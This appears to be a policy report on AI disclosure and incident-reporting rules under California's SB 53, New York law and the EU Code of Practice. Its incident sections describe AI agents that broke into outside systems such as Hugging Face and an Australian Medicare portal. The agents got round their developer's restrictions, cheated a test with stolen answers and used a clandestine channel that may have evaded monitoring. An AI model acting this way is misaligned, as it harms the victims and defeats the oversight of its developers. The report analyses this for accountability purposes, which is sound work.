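> We assessed this model for catastrophic risk under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. An outside evaluator took part in one assessment. We completed the review that our framework requires before release.

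The act does not clearly rule out a summary this short. A water utility reading it would not learn which attacks the model had attempted, how close it came to the threshold, or whether the outside evaluator had looked at hacking. The ban on materially misleading statements may require more detail, since "did not reach" could mislead if the model had only narrowly missed the threshold. Even then, the act excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Before the bill became law, an analysis for the California State Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach".

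Developers can publish much more, and some do. Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in a model card before any American law required one. The act encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

Readers learn the most from a system card by comparing it with the developer's framework. The card should report a result for each threshold in the framework, and a reader who can't find one can ask the company about that threshold. However, the four summaries cover only what the developer did under its framework, so a company that never promised to test for a danger doesn't have to publish a result for it.

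### The EU model report

The AI Office receives a much fuller document, the model report. In it, a signatory has to argue that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, give details of the safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. For instance, a developer might argue that its model is safe to sell because it refuses to attack industrial equipment. If users found a reliable way round the refusals, the argument would fail and the developer would have to update the report.

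As evidence, the developer must then include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human performance where it can. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples let an official see details that are missing from the score. For example, a model that failed to break into a simulated power station may have made no progress, or it may have been one command away from succeeding when time ran out.

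The report also covers:

- the risks with safeguards in place, compared with the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities;
- the limitations of the safeguards, and the security measures around the model;
- available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for having used none;
- the techniques the developer plans to use on the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ.

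The developer must give the AI Office the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything) and the principles the model is supposed to follow. This requirement is particularly relevant to public debate. X's published guideline let researchers trace Grok's slant, and the AI Office should have the material to check every signatory's model in a similar way.

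The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must meanwhile send an interim report with its justification for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. Europeans may therefore use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the test results. A signatory must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

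Publication is much more limited. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they decide in the first instance whether it is necessary. They need not publish one for a model in the "similarly safe or safer" category. A published summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

Most companies large enough to have to submit a model report will also publish a California system card. This partly fills the gap for infrastructure but not for elections, which California's definition leaves out. A developer could therefore report its findings about manipulation only to the AI Office.

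### Internal-use summaries

Large developers must send their summaries to OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. SB 53 does not list what the summaries must contain, so a letter stating that the company had assessed its internal models and found the risk acceptable might be enough.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what these summaries should contain and note that New York will also require confidential quarterly ones. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, such as writing training code, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can also use it. Other researchers count only models that a company keeps to itself, which would exclude a commercial model that also helps build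 its successor.

The proposal has four categories:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; where their abilities differ, for example in cyberattacks; the share of internal computing they use | Whether a more dangerous model is on its way, and how fast research is speeding up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How far an error or sabotage could spread before anyone noticed |
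| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of tests for misbehaviour | Whether the safeguards work against a model that resists them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Who could misuse the model, and who would stop it |

Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies won't answer everything, so they pick four priorities: the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, the differences between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that human experts review. They recommend a new report every 90 days or after any significant change in use, whichever comes first. If little has changed, the report can mostly reaffirm the previous one.

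For infrastructure, the capability gap between a developer's internal and public models matters most. If officials learn that an unreleased model is much better at breaking into computer systems, they have time to prepare before customers or thieves get it. Developers can disclose this publicly, as Anthropic did when it announced a large jump in the cyber abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it. For democracy, who can use the internal models matters more, because a few employees with sole use of a very persuasive model would have an advantage that nobody outside the company could see.

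Developers have reasons to withhold information. Figures on computing could reveal their research strategy or push rivals to move faster. A detailed account of a monitoring system might help an attacker, or the monitored model, to evade it. Pressure to publish could also discourage a company from examining itself closely, since it cannot disclose problems it never looked for. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. This protects trade secrets and security fairly well but does less to encourage self-examination because, as they partly concede, a company may be just as reluctant to show a regulator its failings.

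They also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because written claims leave a record that others can hold against them. This argument is more convincing for public documents, because journalists and rivals can compare a published framework with events. SB 53 restricts access to internal-use summaries to OES staff with a specific need to know. If those few officials lack the time or expertise to question a summary, the record will go unused.

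### Redactions and omissions

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A good description can still be useful. Suppose a system card has a gap labelled "flaws the model found in water-pump controllers, withheld for public safety". A utility with such controllers would know to call the manufacturer. If the label reads "technical information, withheld for security", the utility learns almost nothing. The heading above the gap, its length and the card for the previous model can all provide further clues. A new gap in the results on cyberattacks suggests that the latest model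 did something its predecessor could not. (It may also mean that the company has hired a more cautious lawyer.)

Omissions are a bigger problem for readers than redactions. The act requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer that doesn't want to mention a risk to pump controllers can usually write a shorter summary instead of redacting. It then doesn't have to describe or justify what it left out, and readers can't see that anything is missing. A developer that redacts openly may therefore be disclosing more than one whose document looks complete.

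In Europe, developers give the AI Office the unredacted framework and a model report redacted only where national security laws require it. Developers may remove material from the public summaries to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep safeguards effective. The measure on public summaries does not require them to mark what they removed.

### How good the documents are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 index by Bommasani and colleagues. The 2023 average was 37.

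Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The team rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company it scored had submitted its own report, whereas in 2025 the team gathered the information for six companies itself. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Outsiders need that number to work out whether a disclosure law applies.

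IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top. Readers can learn little about catastrophic risk from a high score, because a company can earn points by describing its data suppliers or energy use. The findings about testing are more relevant here. Companies usually published results, but often with too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

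Safety frameworks did worse against a stricter standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A young industry unsurprisingly falls short of aviation, but companies have less excuse for falling short of practices their competitors have already put in writing. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined framework scored 75% and the median company 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

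Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" that left them free to decide later about actions as serious as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Their scores measure written commitments, so a company could score badly despite good practices if its document was thin, or score well with an excellent document that it ignored.

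### Changes that developers do not list

These scores are already going out of date, because six of the twelve companies have since published new versions of their frameworks, according to a collection that Zhu assembled at the Oxford Internet Institute for *Silent Revision* (2026). A score or a utility's plan based on an old version may rely on a promise that the developer has dropped. Zhu measured how often a reader could learn of such a change from the developer's own account of the revision.

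The study covers 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. For each pair, Zhu matched every commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one and looked for additions. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Changes such as renumbering a paragraph were not material.

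Zhu then read the developer's changelog, announcement or marked-up text and put each material change in one of three classes. The change was announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but left out the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. The "silent revision rate" comes in two versions:

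strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

For example, Anthropic made five material changes when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, weakening four commitments and adding one. It also published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which shows all five changes, so both rates are zero (0 ÷ 5).

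Without the redline, a reader would have had only the changelog and a version-history entry. In these, Anthropic disclosed that it had changed how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not in which direction, so that change counts as partly announced. Both omitted a change to the rule for when a risk report must cover an internal model, so that change counts as silent. The strict rate, which counts both changes, would then be 2 out of 5, or 40%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent change, would be 1 out of 5, or 20%.

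Zhu used this revision as an extra check, outside the main twelve. Four of the twelve pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its changes and so has no rate. The other eight had 392 material changes between them:

| Revision | Form of the developer's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
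| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Longer accounts did not help much. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of the 86 changes. Lists did slightly better than prose, but with only eight revisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

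Some of the changes missing from changelogs matter a good deal to outsiders. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access when it released models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It removed the multiple and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta edited the scope of its framework without changing the version number, so two readers could have different documents labeled as the same version. By contrast, Meta stated plainly in a later changelog that the measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

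Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those are counted as changes, the share falls to 48%. The frameworks added new commitments while loosening existing ones, so the 75% does not mean that they lost three-quarters of their force.

Zhu also found that developers were vaguer about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear that they had weakened anything. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may simply be more eager to describe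 what they have built.

The largest doubt about the study concerns the coding. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran all the reliability checks. Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputes, and no other human coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is also one of the companies in the study. Two further Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material, but agreement on whether a developer had announced them was about 0.6 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which is below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions.

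Most of those disagreements concerned the line between announced and partly announced. But during an earlier review of disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so it clearly depends on judgement, while the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. The strict rate has changed less between coders, but it depends on how finely the text is divided, and drops to 49% when the unit is a whole section instead of a single commitment. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether two-thirds is unusually high. The study does establish fairly well that a reader who relies on changelogs will miss a lot.

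The law does not yet prevent developers from relaxing commitments without identifying them. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company could meet either requirement with a paragraph about making its safeguards more flexible. The strict rate was 67% in the five revisions published after SB 53 took effect and 60% in the three before, but these are too few to show what effect the law had.

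Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This seems to require little work, since the people who edited the framework know what they changed. A redline alone seems insufficient, although Zhu suggests it would satisfy the duty automatically. It marks punctuation fixes and dropped commitments in the same way, and in Anthropic's version 3.1 it left the direction of two of the five changes unclear. A short list alongside the redline would solve both problems.

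Readers can save each version, along with any companion documents, and compare the texts themselves. The companion documents matter because commitments move between them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitments on security audits, and a looser passage on independent review appeared in the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework's changelog goes back to December 2025, and an entry from March 2026 records the first risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so readers who did not keep copies cannot check the changelog against them.

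## Reporting an incident on time

A developer can plan its release documents months ahead, but it has to report an incident while its staff are still working out what happened. During 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the computers of outside organisations. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.) According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these break-ins clearly met the American states' definition of a reportable incident. The EU's definition covers more, but lawyers disagree about how much more.

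### The procedure and the deadlines

A developer goes through five steps:

1. Detect the incident. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to alert them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). SB 53 leaves the method to the developer.
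2. Classify it. Someone compares the facts with the legal definition and writes down the conclusion.
3. Start the clock. Each law counts from a slightly different moment.
4. Report what the company knows, even if the investigation is unfinished.
5. Amend the report as more facts emerge.

The National Law Review advises staff to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report. It also suggests rehearsing with a simulated incident. The records matter most when a company decides not to report, because they may be the only evidence that it considered reporting.

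| Law | Event | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, to OES | Discovery |
| California | The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Discovery |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one occurred, or knows enough for a reasonable belief |
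| New York, from January 2027 | The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Discovery |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days, to the AI Office | Awareness that the model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
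| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights under EU law | 15 days | Same |

Starting in January 2027, Illinois will also give developers 72 hours to report. Under New York's "reasonable belief" test, a company cannot wait until its investigation is complete before reporting. California's act has no such wording, so a developer there could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it is sure that the event qualifies.

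California's 24-hour rule is narrower than it looks. It applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and most kinds of critical safety incident require that people have already come to harm. Suppose a developer finds its agent loose in a hospital's network, where it could shut down ventilators but has not yet touched them. The danger is imminent, but unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the act describes, there is probably no critical safety incident and so no 24-hour duty. (Any sensible company would call the hospital anyway.)

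The EU's shortest deadline applies only if a disruption is "irreversible" as well as serious. Engineers usually restore power after a blackout, so a developer could argue that this deadline does not apply. If a model caused the blackout by hacking, the five-day limit for cyberattacks should still apply.

### What goes into a report

A California report contains four items, according to the text of the act on the legal research site Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The EU Code requires much more. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items:

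1. the start and end dates;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of its involvement;
6. what the developer has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed;
9. related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

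The first report covers items 1 to 7, as far as the developer knows them, and must note any gaps. The seventh item could matter most to infrastructure, because a developer that knows how its model entered one utility's systems could recommend that officials warn every utility with the same equipment. California's report has no equivalent item, so OES would have to work out from a short description whether anyone needs a warning.

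A California developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it can leave a mistaken first account uncorrected. The Code requires a developer to send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer can report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less reluctant to report a doubtful case.

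If OES designates a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, SB 53 lets a developer declare that it will follow that rule instead. Breaking the federal rule then violates the California act. But Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report a breakout.

### The Hugging Face attack under California law

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, but New York's and Illinois's use the same definition.

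| Kind of critical safety incident in SB 53 | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody suffered injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because there were no mass casualties and financial losses were limited |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but again nobody suffered injury |
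| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the attack may meet some of the conditions of the fourth kind but does not clearly meet them all.

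The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks like deception, but they may simply have been trying every available way to solve the task, and the first public accounts did not establish whether they had tried to hide their actions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, a Portuguese report from November, describes them exchanging tens of thousands of messages on a clandestine forum. This makes it more plausible that they subverted OpenAI's monitoring, although agents can use an unauthorised channel without deceiving anyone.

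The exception for tests is less of an obstacle, because OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack in a closed environment. It had not designed the test to see whether they would attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The attack fell far short of causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and if a gain in hacking ability were enough, most improvements in AI models would count. But the states' definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the attack showed that frontier models could carry one out against a real company without being instructed to. Someone who had thought this unlikely would have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk, however small the damage. On balance, a cautious developer would have reported the attack, though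 one that didn't could have reasonably defended that decision.

If the attack qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to tell OES. The 72-hour rule would have given it until 23 July. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July, so a shorter deadline would have changed little, but a clearer definition would have made a report to OES compulsory. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI also sent OES a report, because such reports are confidential.

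### Whether OpenAI owed Europe a report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
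- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list does not include cyberattacks, but the Code does, with the five-day limit. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But that guidance is not binding, and they consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act did cover the attack but warns that it may not cover future incidents.

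A lawyer could argue in two ways that the attack fits the Act's list. Damage to Hugging Face's systems might be serious harm to property. Or, if the agents had exposed Europeans' personal data, the attack might have led to an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Neither argument is certain to succeed, especially the second, since Fischer and Presta report that most known rogue attacks exposed no personal data.

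OpenAI signed the Code in 2025 and so chose to show compliance by following it, which makes it awkward to ignore the Code's explicit deadline for cyberattacks. OpenAI could still argue that the Code only sets deadlines for incidents that the Act already covers, but the safer reading for a signatory is that it should report within five days. A developer that has not signed would have a much stronger case for not reporting.

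A second dispute is over whether the Act applied at all while OpenAI was still testing. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It does not specify what happens when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty.

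By October the Commission was more definite, with its spokesman Thomas Regnier saying it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against any provider whose loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, countered that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Only a court can settle the question, but the Commission's reading suits the purpose of the law better, since Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether or not OpenAI had put the model on sale.

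Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before the public learned of them, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. OpenAI presumably contacted them by 21 July, well within the five days. That early briefing may not have been the written report that the Code describes, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, confirms that OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the attack as an incident. The AI Office could not have penalised a failure to report at the time, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August.

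OpenAI's other incidents suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a report about an incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had made the incident public and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information.

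Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) states that the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI reported it, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out whether one exists.

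### The 84 days before Australia was told

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited about a month after the discovery and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

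The event probably did not trigger a reporting deadline in California. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below a catastrophe, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth kind of incident requires.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe. Opening files does not disrupt critical infrastructure, let alone irreversibly, and it is hard to see how access to an Australian government's files infringes EU law on fundamental rights. The best argument for a report is that the Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and its wording does not require the victim to be in Europe. The five days would have started in August, when OpenAI learned that its agent was involved. OpenAI could reply that the breach was not serious, or that it did not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

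Suppose, though, that every law had covered the breach. If OpenAI waited a month, it found out on about 10 August, 53 days after the intrusion. The deadlines would then have been:

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours | 13 August | 56 |
| The EU Code's 5 days | 15 August | 58 |
| California's 15 days | 25 August | 68 |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 84 |

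Even the strictest rule would have left almost two-thirds of the delay in place, because OpenAI took longer to discover the intrusion than to report it.

None of these reports would have gone to Australia either. The ordinary deadlines require a developer to tell its regulator, not the victim. SB 53 lets OES pass reports to other American authorities but does not mention foreign governments. Data-breach laws often require the people affected to be warned, but usually by the organisation that holds the data, which in this case was relying on OpenAI to tell it about the incident.

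A developer that breaks into someone else's system should therefore contact the owner directly, whether or not it also reports to the regulator. It could send what it knows within a day or two, say what it has not yet confirmed, and make sure someone responsible for security receives the message. OpenAI could have done this in August before finishing its investigation.

### Why incidents go unreported

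A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives developers little reason to look for incidents. Suppose two companies' agents cause the same reportable incident on the same day. One company notices within an hour and has 15 days to report to OES. The other keeps poor records, notices six months later and also has 15 days. If it never notices, it complies with the deadline without reporting anything. Careful monitoring therefore brings legal duties and bad publicity that a careless company can avoid.

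Lawmakers could address this by starting the clock when a reasonably diligent company would have discovered the incident, as American health-privacy rules already do for data breaches. Starting it at the moment of the incident would not work, because companies cannot report what they do not know. Under the diligence standard, a developer would have to justify how well it monitored for incidents as well as how quickly it reported them. Until the law changes, developers' safety frameworks offer some help. For example, if a large developer promises in its framework to review its agents' activity every day, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when it does not.

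Near misses are another gap in the reporting rules. The failed attempt on the Monterrey water utility's control systems is valuable evidence for other utilities, but it caused no injury or disruption, so neither the state laws nor the EU's list of harms clearly covers it. Hennis points out that the Code mentions near misses in three places, although the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying systemic risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their framework or update a model report. The AI Office may therefore read about a near miss eventually, but signatories don't have to report it within days.

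Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition of an incident to include events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that show a failure of safety or security. They argue that the states have set an exceptionally high threshold for a report containing little more than a date and a brief summary. A developer often needs to investigate before it can tell whether an event involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe, but the state laws make these findings a condition of reporting.

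A wider definition could swamp small agencies with trivial reports and take engineers away from containing the incident. To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a simple notice first and the details after they have resolved the event, or report less urgent incidents periodically and in aggregate. They would also let agencies adjust the rules as some kinds of event become familiar. This seems a good trade, provided that somebody at the agency reads the notices. The details Arnold and Llerena want include how the developer detected the breach, how quickly it warned those affected, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether any harm was continuing, none of which California asks for.

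Small harms that add up are even harder to classify. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises draft EU guidance for assuming that one AI system causes one event. The guidance covers AI systems in high-risk uses, which fall under a different part of the Act, but the same assumption would be a problem for general-purpose models. An influence operation might use several models to write thousands of posts over many months, with no single post doing serious harm. The campaign as a whole might infringe fundamental rights that EU law protects, but a 15-day reporting period would have no obvious start date.

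People outside the company may also find out before its regulator does. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

These outsiders have limited ways to start an official process. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. In the EU, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the obligations of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to report incidents. Companies that build products on a developer's model have their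 own complaints channel, and insiders can report anonymously. A water utility that finds someone else's agent in its network probably can't use either channel, though it can still write to the AI Office or contact the developer.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon on 9 November 2026 that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked the full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her remarks do not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law, since a company cannot report an incident it has missed and need not report one that does not meet the legal definition.

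The AI Office had already requested information about the summer's incidents because it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Diário de Notícias reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. A regulator that received a report of every incident would already know the answers to the first three questions.

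According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wants information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, developers will take longer to notice what their agents have done, so the legal deadlines will start later.

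## Using disclosures to judge risks to infrastructure

Incident reports go mainly to regulators and arrive after something has gone wrong. A power company or water utility has to decide beforehand which software flaws to fix first, which equipment to take off the internet and how much to spend on monitoring. It has little information to guide it beyond what developers and outside testers publish. A national cybersecurity agency may also see confidential results, but it starts with the same questions.

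### What an operator needs to know

| Question | Where to look | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What attacks can the model carry out? | System card; tests by governments and security firms | Under US state law, results for attacks that humans direct |
| How reliably? | Outside tests that give the number of attempts | Success rates against defended networks |
| At what cost? | A few outside tests | Any figure that a law requires |
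| Who can use it? | Release announcements | The names of customers with special access |
| Which safeguards stand in the way? | System card | Their known weaknesses, which go to the EU's AI Office in the model report |
| When will open models match it? | Outside comparisons | Any forecast by the developer |
| Who is attacking with it, and how? | Voluntary threat reports | Attacks that the developer missed or could not see |
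| Who else depends on it? | Nothing public | Everything |

An operator needs several of these answers together to estimate its risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, criticise developers for treating test scores as if they measured risk directly. They multiply four factors instead:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

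Suppose ten groups each attack two small utilities a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success causes $4 million in damage. The expected harm is 10 × 2 × 0.05 × $4 million, or $4 million a year. A model that doubles the chance of success raises this to $8 million. If it also doubles the number of groups and the attempts each one makes, the expected harm is $32 million. Test results mainly help estimate the chance of success. An operator needs threat reports to estimate the number of groups and how often each attacks, and it knows the likely damage better than any developer does.

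Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including the disruption of infrastructure. They estimated that the AI available at the time increased the harm from seven of them, with no single factor accounting for most of the increase. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and language models made the estimates for the other eight. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but the formula is still useful for identifying which facts an operator lacks.

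### Reading a cyber test result

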